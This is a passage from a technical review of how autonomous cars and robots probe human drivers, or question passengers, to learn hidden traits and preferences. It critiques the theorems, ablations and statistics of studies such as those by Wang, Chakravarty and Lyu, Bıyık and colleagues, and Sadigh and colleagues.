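Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu plan probes over several seconds and use a single number, *clarity*, to set both the incentive to probe and the safety margin. The measure comes from Agrawal and Panagou (2023), in *Sensor-based Planning and Control for Robotic Systems*, who developed it for robots on tasks such as mapping ocean temperatures. If the belief about a trait is a bell curve with variance $P$, its clarity is

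$$q = \frac{1}{1+P}.$$

Clarity is close to 0 when the car knows almost nothing about the trait and 1 when it knows the trait exactly. Equal amounts of evidence raise it by less and less. Suppose that the variance starts at 4 and each observation adds 1 to the *precision*, $1/P$. Clarity then rises from 0.20 to 0.56, 0.69 and 0.76. When observations add precision at a steady rate $s$ and the trait drifts randomly at rate $Q$, Agrawal and Panagou show that clarity changes at the rate

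$$\frac{dq}{dt} = s(1-q)^2 - Q q^2.$$

If the trait drifts, clarity levels off at $1/(1+\sqrt{Q/s})$, so some incentive to probe remains, as it should. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu leave out drift, so clarity never falls in their model.

Clarity also depends on the units. If the car's estimate of a driver's desired speed has a standard deviation of 2 m/s, its clarity is 0.20 in m/s but 0.02 in km/h. Changing the units without retuning would change how much the car probes and how much room it leaves.

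To choose a plan, the controller predicts the variance at each step with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating bell-curve beliefs. It minimises the driving cost plus

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-q_k),$$

where $N$ is 40 steps of a tenth of a second for merging and 60 for the intersection. Because the penalty averages over the whole plan, it rewards learning early. The rewards used by Sadigh and colleagues and by Wang, Lyu and Dolan depended only on the first and last beliefs.

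Clarity also determines how much room the car must leave. Let the predicted distance from a collision have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of the worst 5% of cases is then $\mu - 2.06\sigma$, and the controller asks for

$$\mu - 2.06\,\sigma \;\ge\; h_{\text{safe}} + \kappa P.$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 m, the basic margin $h_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 m, and $\kappa$ is 1 m per unit of variance. The car must plan for an average distance of 4.03 m when $P = 2$, but only 2.28 m when $P = 0.25$. A second rule limits how quickly the car can use up any distance beyond the required margin, and this limit loosens as clarity rises. Both rules are soft, meaning that a plan can violate them but incurs a penalty.

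The changing margin gives the car a second reason to probe. If a plan reduces the variance, the car can drive closer to the other vehicle later in that plan, which may lower the driving cost. The controller could therefore choose to probe even when $\lambda$ is zero.

### What the bound on probing guarantees

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu prove that the information penalty can never make the controller give up much once the car is fairly certain. Let $J$ be the driving cost of a plan, including its penalties for breaking the safety rules. Let $U^*$ be the controller's plan and $U^0$ the plan it would choose without the information penalty. If the solver finds a plan within $\varepsilon$ of the best, then

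$$J(U^*) - J(U^0) \le \lambda(1-q) + \varepsilon.$$

The proof relies on the fact that clarity can't fall below its current value $q$ during a plan, so the information penalty always lies between zero and $\lambda(1-q)$. The controller can therefore save at most $\lambda(1-q)$ on that penalty, and it won't accept a larger increase in driving cost. The limit on that increase is $0.8\lambda$ at a clarity of 0.2 and $0.1\lambda$ at 0.9.

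Other measures of uncertainty have the same property. For a planner with a finite list of driver types, the expected information gain lies between zero and the current entropy, so the planner never accepts an increase in predicted cost of more than $\lambda$ times that entropy. The bound does not apply to the actual cost on the road.

A second theorem compares the controller with one that knows the trait. At each step, it measures the extra predicted driving cost of the controller's plan over the informed controller's plan from the same situation. Let $g$ be the expected average of this extra cost over all the steps of an encounter, $a$ the expected average of $1-q$, and $e$ the expected average solver error. For some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, the theorem implies

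$$g \;\le\; C_1\, a + C_2 \sqrt{a} + e.$$

If every observation adds the same precision, $a$ falls towards zero as the encounter goes on, and the bound shrinks towards the average solver error. But the theorem does not show that the car will learn. If the car stays where every type of driver behaves alike, clarity stays constant and the bound does not shrink.

Both results assume that the trait is fixed. The second also assumes that the driving cost varies smoothly with the belief and that the variance is *calibrated*, meaning that the average squared error of the estimate is no larger than the variance. Calibration is the harder condition to meet with people, because the filter predicts the variance from the car's plan and the positions of the vehicles, regardless of whether the driver's responses make sense. Suppose a driver slows down because of a phone call rather than to make room. The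 estimate moves towards "cooperative", clarity rises as usual, and the required margin shrinks, so the car stops probing and drives closer to that driver even though its estimate is wrong.

### Success rates and sampling error

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu compared five planners in two scenarios, merging and an intersection without traffic signals, and ran each planner 500 times in each.

| Planner | Merging: success | Merging: collisions | Merging: time | Intersection: success | Intersection: collisions | Intersection: time |
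|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu | 94.6% | 1.2% | 5.97 s | 93.2% | 1.4% | 7.45 s |
| Knaup and colleagues | 92.6% | 1.4% | 5.50 s | 91.6% | 1.6% | 6.48 s |
| Hu and Fisac | 91.4% | 1.6% | 5.73 s | 90.4% | 1.6% | 8.65 s |
| Sadigh and colleagues | 86.6% | 3.0% | 5.72 s | 84.4% | 3.2% | 7.14 s |
| Risk-aware planner with no model of the trait | 85.6% | 3.2% | 6.06 s | 82.6% | 3.8% | 7.80 s |

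In merging, the top three planners succeeded in 473, 463 and 457 runs. The top planner's 2-point lead over Knaup and colleagues' planner has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from −1 to 5 points. Its 3.2-point lead over Hu and Fisac's planner has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it is borderline significant even before correcting for multiple comparisons. With both scenarios pooled, the lead over Hu and Fisac's planner is fairly convincing, at 3.0 points with a standard error of 1.2, but the lead over Knaup and colleagues' planner is still uncertain, at 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.1. An 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference in merging would require about 2,300 runs per planner.

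The top three can't be ranked by collision rate either, because they had six, seven and eight collisions in merging. Most of the difference in success comes from the 21, 30 and 35 runs that ended with neither a collision nor a completed merge. The new controller clearly beats the bottom two planners, leading by at least 8 points in both scenarios.

The new controller also had the highest average clarity in merging, 0.84 compared with 0.69 for the planner of Knaup and colleagues. This shows that it gathers the kind of information it rewards, but clarity measures how narrow the belief is, not whether it is correct. The controller took an average of 0.32 seconds to compute a plan in merging and 0.65 seconds at the intersection, both longer than the 0.1-second time step. The planner of Knaup and colleagues took 0.08 seconds in merging.

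Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu reimplemented all four rivals and adapted them to their own simulation. They tuned three of them on separate runs but kept the published settings for Knaup and colleagues' planner, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They based Hu and Fisac's planner on the original code but changed its model of how people respond. Sadigh and colleagues' planner is designed to seek information, yet in merging it used less than a tenth as much control effort as the new controller, and its average clarity was the same to three decimal places in every run. It seems to have barely probed, so its low score is weak evidence about rewards for information.

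The comparison leaves out the planner of Chakravarty and colleagues, even though Chakravarty and Lyu worked on both papers, which use the same ranges of vehicle speeds. That planner had slightly higher success rates, 96% and 94%, but it was tested with different simulated drivers. Its average merging time was 2.03 seconds, little more than a third of the shortest time in the table above, which also suggests that the two tests aren't comparable.

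### Does explicit probing now beat implicit probing?

In 2022, Hu and Fisac found that their implicit planner did better than a similar one with a separate reward for information. A newer controller with such a reward has since scored higher than both their planner and that of Knaup and colleagues, which is also implicit. But we can't attribute its higher score to that reward, because the controller also differs from both planners in its safety rules, predictions and solver, and its changing margin gives it an implicit reason to probe.

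An *ablation study*, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, gives better evidence. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu compared four versions in 2,880 runs, varying how cooperative or aggressive the drivers were and how noisy the car's observations were.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best estimate as certain | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
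| Fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Seeks information, without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Full controller | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

If the four versions shared the runs equally, each had 720. The version that sought information without an adaptive margin succeeded 1.5 percentage points more often than the one with a fixed margin, which is within the sampling error. It was 1.7 seconds faster but had four times as many collisions. Adding the adaptive margin raised success by another 4.7 points, about three standard errors, and reduced the collision rate to 0.9%. These results are stronger evidence for linking the safety margin to uncertainty than for the information penalty.

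The published ablation does not include the version needed to settle the question, which would keep the adaptive margin but remove the information penalty. If that version performed as well as the full controller, the benefit would come from implicit probing, and the results would agree with Hu and Fisac's.

### Less clarity to gain, but more to decide

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu fade the incentive to probe because, they argue, the marginal value of information falls as the belief becomes more certain. They prove this for clarity, but not for the value of information to the car's decision. In the earlier merging example, the first nudge was worth 0.10 to the decision and the second 0.64. If "pushy" is coded as 0 and "courteous" as 1, the clarity of the same beliefs starts at 0.80, and the first nudge raises it by an expected 0.06 and the second by an expected 0.04. The clarity gain therefore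 falls by more than a third while the value to the decision rises sixfold.

Planning several seconds ahead reduces this problem, because the controller can count the benefits of both nudges in a single plan. The problem remains, however, because the controller plans a fixed sequence of commands around its current best estimate of the trait. It can account for the smaller margin that a narrower belief would allow, but not for the chance that a response will lead it to switch between merging ahead and merging behind. It could therefore stop probing when one more response would have settled that choice.

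## Experiments that combine demonstrations with questions

A passenger knows what sort of driving they like and has a reason to tell the car, so the car can ask questions instead of provoking a reaction. It can also learn from a *demonstration*, in which the passenger drives the way they want to be driven. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons to train agents on nine video games. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, a method for robots that needs much less data. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) added to DemPref a better way of choosing questions, a proof about the order in which to use demonstrations and questions,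 and a rule for when to stop asking.

### From a demonstration to a question

DemPref starts with one or more demonstrations. It then repeatedly shows the person two *trajectories*, meaning complete paths with their speeds, and asks which is better. The utility of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum $\omega\cdot\Phi(\xi)$ of known features. For driving, the features are distance from the lane centre, speed, heading and the smallest distance to another vehicle. The weights $\omega$ are the hidden trait. Both stages use the Boltzmann model, with

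$$P(\xi^D \mid \omega) \propto e^{\beta_D\,\omega\cdot\Phi(\xi^D)}$$

for a demonstration $\xi^D$, and

$$P(\text{choose } \xi_1 \mid \omega) = \frac{e^{\omega\cdot\Phi(\xi_1)}}{e^{\omega\cdot\Phi(\xi_1)} + e^{\omega\cdot\Phi(\xi_2)}}$$

for an answer. In most of the experiments by Bıyık and colleagues, $\beta_D$ was 0.02, compared with an implied 1 for answers, so the system treated demonstrations as much noisier. This makes sense for a robot arm that is hard to steer. Even skilled demonstrations can mislead, because people may not want to be driven the way they drive. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people prefer an automated car to be more timid than they are.

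The initial belief is the demonstration formula multiplied by a uniform prior. It omits the term that would make the probabilities of all possible demonstrations add up to one. This avoids a hard calculation but can distort the belief, because the omitted term depends on $\omega$. If one feature were speed, for example, even a slow demonstration would count as evidence that the person likes speed, though weaker evidence than a fast one.

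Palan and colleagues chose questions by *volume removal*, which favors pairs where the system considers both answers equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this rule gives its highest possible score to a choice between two identical trajectories. They replaced it with the expected information gain from the answer $q$ to a question $Q$, which they write as

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,H(q \mid Q, \omega).$$

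The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's uncertainty when answering. A question that compares two identical trajectories scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half of all passengers prefer each option, and each passenger picks the one they prefer 80% of the time, the question scores 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, the same as the nudge in the merging example. Bıyık and colleagues describe a car that knows only that its passenger likes to merge at a speed between 20 and 30 mph. Asking the passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph would divide the range in half, but nobody could feel the difference.

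### Why demonstrations come first

Bıyık and colleagues argue that a system should collect demonstrations before it asks anything. Let $D$ be the demonstrations, $q^*$ the answers to the questions the system chooses after seeing them, and $\tilde q$ the answers to the questions it would have chosen without them. The proof compares the total information from each order:

$$I(\omega; D) + I(\omega; q^* \mid D) \;\ge\; I(\omega; D) + I(\omega; \tilde q \mid D).$$

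A demonstration provides the same evidence whenever it happens, but it can help only in choosing questions that come after it. This assumes that being asked questions doesn't change how the person demonstrates, that the time and effort a question takes depend only on the question, and that watching takes none.

The inequality always holds for a single question, because the system picks the best question given the demonstrations. It can fail when there are several questions, because the system chooses greedily, looking only one question ahead. Suppose a passenger wants to go either fast or slow and to leave either short or long gaps, with all four combinations equally likely. The car can ask two questions, which the passenger always answers correctly. Without a demonstration, the car asks about speed and then about gaps, and learns the combination for certain.

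Now suppose the passenger drives first, and the demonstration matches the combination they want half the time and each of the others one time in six. The most informative question is "Exactly this combination, or another?", because the two answers are equally likely. If the passenger says "another", three combinations remain, and one more question may not identify the right one. The car fails one time in three, though it would have succeeded every time if it had asked its questions first. Planning both questions together would avoid this. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that greedy information gain has no performance guarantee, but their proof doesn't address the problem.

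### When to stop asking

Each question takes up the person's time, so the system subtracts a cost $c(Q)$ from its expected information gain and stops when

$$\max_Q\,\big[I(\omega; q \mid Q) - c(Q)\big] < 0.$$

Bıyık and colleagues prove that it is optimal to stop when no single question is currently expected to provide enough information to justify asking it. The expected information from a list of questions is never more than the sum of what each would provide on its own, so no list would be worth asking either.

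The proof covers lists of questions fixed in advance, but a system can choose its second question after hearing the first answer. Suppose half of all passengers care only about speed and half only about gaps, and each passenger is equally likely to prefer more or less of the thing they care about. They answer at random when asked about the other thing. A question about speed then has an expected gain of 0.5 bits. Asking which of the two matters has an expected gain of 0.53 bits if passengers answer correctly 90% of the time. If each question carries a penalty equivalent to 0.6 bits, the rule stops immediately. But a follow-up question about whichever thing the passenger named would add 0.9 bits, bringing the total expected gain to 1.43 bits, which exceeds the combined penalty of 1.2. The rule can therefore stop too early, just as a planner that looked only one nudge ahead never started probing.

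Someone also has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of the passenger's time. The rule counts every bit equally, even if it wouldn't change how the car drives.

### Tests with simulated users and a robot arm

Bıyık and colleagues first measured how many questions a demonstration can replace. They simulated users in three tasks and compared the learned weights with the true ones. After one demonstration, 10 questions worked as well as 30 questions alone in the driving task, 35 in a lunar landing game and 20 with a simulated robot arm. Three demonstrations were better than one in the landing game and early in the driving task, but worse with the arm, where good demonstrations are harder to give. Extra demonstrations can therefore slow learning if they concentrate the system's estimate on the wrong range of weights.

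In one study, 15 people taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations alone and one that used a single demonstration and 15 questions. The robot then performed the task in a different layout. Participants thought the robot trained with questions did the task better, and they preferred that system for future use (both $p < 0.05$). The system without questions often learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that the robot didn't try to reach the goal. Participants did not find the questions easier than demonstrating ($p = 0.30$), and several complained that the system took about 45 seconds to produce each question.

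Those questions came from volume removal. To compare this method with information gain, the researchers asked each participant 15 questions of each kind in a random order. Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks, one of them driving, and 12 took part in a task with the real arm. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks ($p < 0.005$). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions ($p < 0.05$). However, Bıyık and colleagues cite later research showing that easy questions can make people think the robot has learned less than it has.

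The test of the ordering theorem used 100 simulated users in each of four tasks. Using the demonstration before 15 questions was consistently but only slightly better than adding it afterwards. Leaving it out was much worse, especially after only a few questions, so having a demonstration mattered far more than its timing. The conditions suited the theorem, because each demonstration was the best trajectory for that user in a set of 500,000 possible questions, without the clumsiness of a real person's demonstration.

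The stopping rule ended the questions close to the point where total information minus cost was highest. The researchers had first tuned the cost on 100 other simulated users so that the rule would stop when learning levelled off. This shows that a well-chosen cost also works for similar users, but it doesn't show how to choose one for a real passenger.

### Asking during the drive

In DemPref, the robot asks all its questions before it acts. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) let a car ask questions while driving on a simulated highway. At each step, the car can move left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Passengers differ in their preferred lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. The car considers pairs of actions it could ask about, predicts how each answer would change its belief about the passenger's preferences, and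 estimates how much better its next action would then be. It asks the best question if the expected improvement is above a threshold.

In one example, the car is behind a slower vehicle and can't move further left. Some passengers would want to overtake on the right and others to slow down, so the car asks. On an open road, the same uncertainty about the passenger might not affect any decision, so the car would not ask. The difference between the two cases is the value of information. The paper defines this value correctly in words, but its printed formula averages the best action's value over preferences as if the car already knew them, which would make every question worth exactly zero.

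To keep the calculation fast, the car assumes that it will ask no more questions, which makes it too pessimistic about the future. It also averages each action's value over the possible preferences, as QMDP does, which makes it too optimistic. Myers and colleagues suggest that the two errors partly cancel.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of questions but worsens the match to the passenger's preferences. Myers and colleagues varied the threshold in simulation to measure this trade-off, and their method scored higher than two others that asked similar numbers of questions. One asked at random times, and the other asked when it was uncertain about the value of its best action. They then tested all three methods with 22 people, who each answered questions over five drives per method.

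| | Expected value | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Immediate repeats of a question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The new method's clearest advantages are in speed and the timing of its questions. The differences in lane-keeping are within sampling error, and timing is the only rating on which the new method significantly beat the uncertainty-based one. Most of the uncertainty-based method's questions were repeats, so simply banning repeats might have removed much of the difference between the two methods.

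Myers and colleagues also assume that passengers answer instantly. They recognise that this is unrealistic in city driving, and suggest that the car predict several steps ahead which questions will matter, so that people have time to reply.

### Learning from other drivers first

A car can also collect observations before the passenger gets in. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) tuned five planner weights that penalise acceleration, braking, cornering forces and abrupt changes in them. For each question, the passenger experienced two settings and chose one. The system then updated its estimate of how much the passenger would like all the other settings.

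Bad settings are uncomfortable to try, so the researchers used recordings of skilled drivers to narrow the search. They had 22 laps of a 2.4 km track, covering five driving styles. They used four of the styles to build a "virtual decision-maker", a model that rates settings higher when they resemble human driving. Before questioning the passenger, the system received the model's comparisons for the 243 pairs of settings it could separate most easily. The system treated these comparisons as noisier than the passenger's answers, so that the passenger could overrule them.

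The fifth style served as a simulated passenger. In one run, the standard method needed about 60 comparisons, or 120 laps, to match the new method's result after one comparison. Over five runs of each, the new method was consistently better, and it mostly avoided extreme speeds and uncomfortable combinations of braking and cornering. But the simulated passenger, like the virtual decision-maker, judged settings by how closely they resembled recorded driving on the same track. A real passenger who wanted a gentler ride than any of these drivers gave would be a harder test.

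### Dialogue and silent observation

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, built a search-and-rescue drone that can either talk to a person or watch them. When it talks, it first works out which object the person means. It then lists the routes that would be best under different assumptions about which obstacles it can pass, and asks only about obstacles that could affect the choice. If $s$ is what the drone knows and $U$ is a set of obstacles to ask about, the lowest expected cost of settling on a route is

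$$V(s) = \min_U \big\{10 + |U| + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\},$$

where $s'$ is what it knows after the answer. Each question costs 10 and each obstacle in it costs another 1. $V(s)$ is zero once only one route remains. Unlike DemPref's greedy rule, this calculation takes follow-up questions into account.

In tests with a real drone, the system asked an average of 1.3 questions, compared with 2.7 for a system that asked about every uncertainty. The researchers report this as a 51.9% reduction in "interaction cost". Both systems succeeded every time, while one that never asked succeeded a third of the time. These success rates seem to come from one flight for each of three commands. In 25 simulated scenarios, each repeated five times, the drone also succeeded every time and asked 56.8% fewer questions.

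When the drone watches, it infers which task the person is heading for from their position and direction. If the task needs two agents, the drone joins the person. Otherwise, it does something else. This cut the time to finish real tasks by 25.4% compared with a robot that always went to the nearest task.

The type of task determines whether the drone talks or watches, so the experiments don't test a choice between the two. Fang and colleagues leave switching during a task to future work, and propose that the drone ask when it becomes less confident about what the person is doing. At present, if its confidence falls below 50% while watching, it keeps its current target.

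### Why traffic is different

Watching before asking works for DemPref because the person deliberately shows the robot what they want. A stranger holding speed in the next lane reveals very little about their preferences. In the merging example, watching for one step yielded an expected 0.004 bits of information, far too little to improve the choice of a probe.

Watching also uses up time that the car needs for probing. If that car has time for two nudges before its lane ends and spends half that time watching, it can nudge only once, which isn't worthwhile. Bıyık and colleagues' theorem doesn't include a deadline, so the robot can always ask the same questions later.

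A question also doesn't alter the traffic, whereas a nudge changes the gap, the other driver's speed and perhaps their mood. The cost of a nudge depends on where the cars are at that moment, so the theorem's assumption about costs no longer holds. The other driver's behavior afterwards is partly a reaction to the nudge, so watching after a nudge may reveal more than watching for the same time before it, which reverses the argument for watching first.

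Finally, the other driver has not agreed to help and may have a reason to mislead. They may keep their place in the queue by closing the gap, whereas a passenger who misstates their preferences gets a worse ride.

The theorem still supports using everything the car has already seen when it chooses a probe, since this requires no further observation. It doesn't justify delaying a safe probe to observe more.

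## Evidence from people in driving simulators and on roads

Few of the planners described so far have been tested with people who were free to respond as they liked. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues tested theirs with eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26, in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The three scenarios were the same as in the simulations. Each person drove near an active car, whose planner was rewarded for gaining information, and near a passive one. They drove near each car both while watching the road and while playing a game on a phone.

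| Scenario | Active car's probe | Attentive drivers | How the car treated distracted drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring motorway lanes | Nudged into the driver's lane | Kept further away than distracted drivers | Moved back into its own lane |
| Driver behind the car | Braked | Kept further away than distracted drivers | Braked less |
| Intersection | Inched forward | Slowed and did not cross | Stopped, and even backed up |

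On average, the cars assigned a probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when the driver was watching the road and 0.34 when the driver was playing the game. These averages combine the active and passive cars and all moments of each run, including the start, when neither car had much evidence about the driver. The active car's estimates were closer to the truth than the passive car's for both kinds of driver. Attentive and distracted people drove so similarly around the passive car that their paths did little to distinguish them.

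The probes worked on real people even though they did not follow the planner's model exactly, which the simulations could not show. But the hidden trait was attention, which the researchers controlled with a phone. Courteous and pushy drivers may both be watching the road, so their reactions to a nudge could be harder to tell apart than those of attentive and distracted drivers.

### F values above 1,000 from eight people

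With only eight participants, the result is less certain than the statistical tests make it look. An F value compares the size of an effect with the unexplained variation in the data. Sadigh and colleagues report F = 3080.3 for the difference between attentive and distracted drivers, and F = 1444.8 for the more important question of whether the active car separated the two states better than the passive car did.

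If each person had contributed one measurement of the active car's advantage over the passive car, an F of 1444.8 would mean that the average advantage was more than 13 times the standard deviation between people. Drivers are very unlikely to be that similar. The analysis included time as a covariate, so it probably counted every update of the car's belief as a separate observation, although successive beliefs in the same run are nearly identical. Counting 100 nearly identical beliefs per run would raise an F of 14 to roughly 1,400.

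An F of 14 from eight people would still be good evidence, with a p-value of about 0.007. The conclusion may well be right, but the published p-values don't measure how reliably it would hold for other drivers.

Sadigh and colleagues also did not ask whether people accepted being probed, or test whether the probes changed how they drove afterwards. The study was too small to measure safety. One run for each person, condition and scenario makes 96 runs, and even if none ended in a collision, that would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%.

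### When a nudge gets no reaction

People sometimes ignore a movement that is meant to influence them. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) reports an experiment in which 30 people followed a slow car on a simulated two-lane road and decided whether to overtake before an oncoming car arrived. The oncoming car either held its speed or, as if inviting them to overtake, braked for two seconds and then sped up again.

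Over 3,438 decisions, the researchers found no evidence that braking by the oncoming car made people more likely to overtake. Their estimates imply that, in average conditions, people overtook about 44% of the time when the oncoming car held its speed. The 95% interval for the effect of hard braking runs from a decrease of about 3 percentage points to an increase of about 7. Hard braking left the oncoming car 20 metres further back than if it had held its speed. By contrast, starting the car 40 metres further away, with the same time to arrival, multiplied the odds of overtaking by nearly seven.

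Timing may be part of the reason, since people usually make this decision within one to three seconds and the braking and recovery took four. Mohammad and colleagues point out that similar nudges had worked at intersections, so a car can't assume a gesture means the same thing in every situation.

### How people settle a merge between themselves

A car that judges drivers by whether they yield must account for what else makes people yield. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people merge 110 times each. The two drivers couldn't see or talk to each other, and they could only accelerate or brake. Neither had right of way, and they would have collided every time if both had kept their speed.

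Ten of the 11 starting situations gave the drivers different positions or speeds. In five of these, the same side went first in every trial without a collision, whichever pair was driving. In a sixth, there was one exception. Who yields can therefore depend much more on the starting situation than on the drivers. Siebinga and colleagues advise caution about research that labels real drivers "rude" or "courteous" according to whether they let someone merge.

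The same caution applies to a probe, which reveals little when courteous and pushy drivers would respond in nearly the same way. Suppose the automated car is so far ahead that a courteous driver yields 98% of the time and a pushy one 95%. If the driver yields, a 0.50 belief that the driver is courteous rises only to 0.51. The experiment probably exaggerates how often responses are this uninformative, because the researchers deliberately avoided most of the situations in which they expected the outcome to be unclear.

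A response would reveal most about the driver in those unclear situations, which are also difficult to resolve. When both drivers started with equal positions and speeds, they typically took longest to get off a collision course. They also collided in 5 of 90 trials, more than in any other situation, but these counts are too small to establish a difference in risk.

The experiment also casts doubt on how most of the planners model people. The drivers chose a level of acceleration, held it, and changed it only at certain moments, rather than continually adjusting their speed to maximise a utility function. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, explain merging in terms of perceived risk and communication, without assuming that people are rational. According to the preprint, *A merging interaction model explains human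 drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), each driver has a plan and forms a belief about the other's plan from how the other car moves. In this model, drivers change their plan when the perceived risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold, or when the risk has stayed low long enough for them to return to normal driving.

The model produced 29 collisions in 990 simulated merges, compared with 28 in the human trials, though the researchers had fitted the drivers' thresholds to the same human data. If the model is roughly right, a small nudge may get no reaction from anyone, because it doesn't raise the risk enough to make a driver reconsider. A lack of response would then show only that the driver's threshold is higher than the risk the nudge created, and finding the threshold would require a riskier probe.

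In this model, a probe also communicates, because the other driver infers a plan from the movement. In one situation, a simulated driver accelerated, then braked after the other driver had already started braking. In 2 of 10 trials, the first driver had to stop completely. Human drivers sometimes misunderstood each other in the same way, and some of those trials ended in a collision. A car that nudges forward to see what happens and then retreats could cause the same confusion.

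### Do people mind?

In the simulator study by Scarì and colleagues, some of the people who merged with an automated car complained of this sort of confusion. One said the car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another described abrupt, unpredictable changes of speed. The researchers had told all 20 participants that they would meet only each other, but the human-driven and automated cars had different colours. Afterwards, 13 said that cars of different colours behaved differently.

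This study can't show how people react to probing itself, and the researchers had to retune the controller for their simulator. There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the automated car and 3 in 400 between people, a difference the paper reports as not statistically significant. The questionnaire asked about colours, which may have encouraged people to look for differences.

Of the 13 people who noticed the differences, five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven said they became more careful. A car learning drivers' preferences could mistake the first group for pushy drivers and the second for courteous ones if it didn't account for having caused these changes.

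*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether people accept probing itself, though it did not involve driving. Its robot moves through a crowd and approaches people to learn about their personalities. The researchers had 20 adults steer a dot around a screen for 160 seconds, heading for targets as they would in daily life. They did not tell the participants that one of the other dots was the robot.

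Sixteen of the 20 participants said no other dot had behaved unacceptably. This is mildly encouraging, but the 95% interval for the share who would object is about 6% to 44%. The researchers had also made the robot less assertive than usual, and they did not test how many people would object to a passive robot. A dot that comes too close on a screen is also much less alarming than a car that does so at speed.

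The robot's estimates were only moderately accurate. Its labels of "aggressive" or "shy" matched a personality questionnaire for 14 of the 20 people, while labelling everyone aggressive would have matched for 11. Ji and colleagues also asked the participants to find out another dot's personality by moving around it. All of them approached it, and 40% collided with it more than three times. So people probe when asked to, though not very skilfully. It is less clear how often they probe unprompted, because the drivers' first moves were already compatible in most of the merges that Siebinga and colleagues recorded.

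### Learning the car's habits

People don't seem to treat a car differently just because it is automated. In one session, Mohammad and colleagues told participants that a person was driving the oncoming car, and found no evidence that this changed how often participants overtook. Experience of how a car behaves has a clearer effect on how people treat it.

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played 20 rounds of an online game in which two cars meet at a one-lane bridge. The faster players crossed, the more money they earned. One group met a cautious car that backed off the bridge whenever the player drove onto it, even when the car had the right of way. Of the 18 people in this group, 16 forced the car back at least once, and they tended to keep doing so after discovering that it worked. Only 32% of the group called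 their own driving fair.

Another 37 people played against a car that retaliated. If a player forced it back, it sounded its horn in the next round and crossed slowly, delaying the player by about 18 seconds. Of the 37, 31 tried bullying the car, but most stopped after a few rounds. One wrote that whatever they gained was "quickly lost in the next round".

People in the first group learned by trial and error to exploit a car that gives up, as the theory suggested they might. Retaliation worked in the game because the car met the same player again immediately and nobody could get hurt. On a road, the car would have to recognise the driver, and blocking that driver would delay everyone behind.

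Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that people also adapt to a car that is rewarded for slowing them down. The car modelled each encounter as a Stackelberg game. Forty-five people chose their moves online, and ten drove in a simulator. Each person had 36 encounters, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

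The online participants passed the car more often by the end, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded at the start. In all three settings, the simulator drivers got further along the road in their last encounter than in their first. They had practised alone until they reached expert scores, which makes general improvement a less likely explanation. But the study had no comparison car that didn't try to influence people, so it can't rule that explanation out.

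One remedy the researchers tried was to make the robot harder to predict. In a separate test, 11 people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone, which had to back up if they didn't let it through. A drone that varied how close people had to come before it yielded spent less time backing up than a predictable one. Unpredictability might keep people yielding, but it could make their preferences harder to learn, because their responses would also depend on their guesses about the robot.

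Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, gave the car a model of how each person might adapt. It planned with POMCPOW, the solver from the freeway simulations, which accounts for how the car's belief will change. Twenty people met each of three cars, this one and two simpler ones, 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. People learned to get past the simpler cars, but by the end the new one was still slowing them down or crossing first. They also rated it less predictable and felt they had to change their own driving more.

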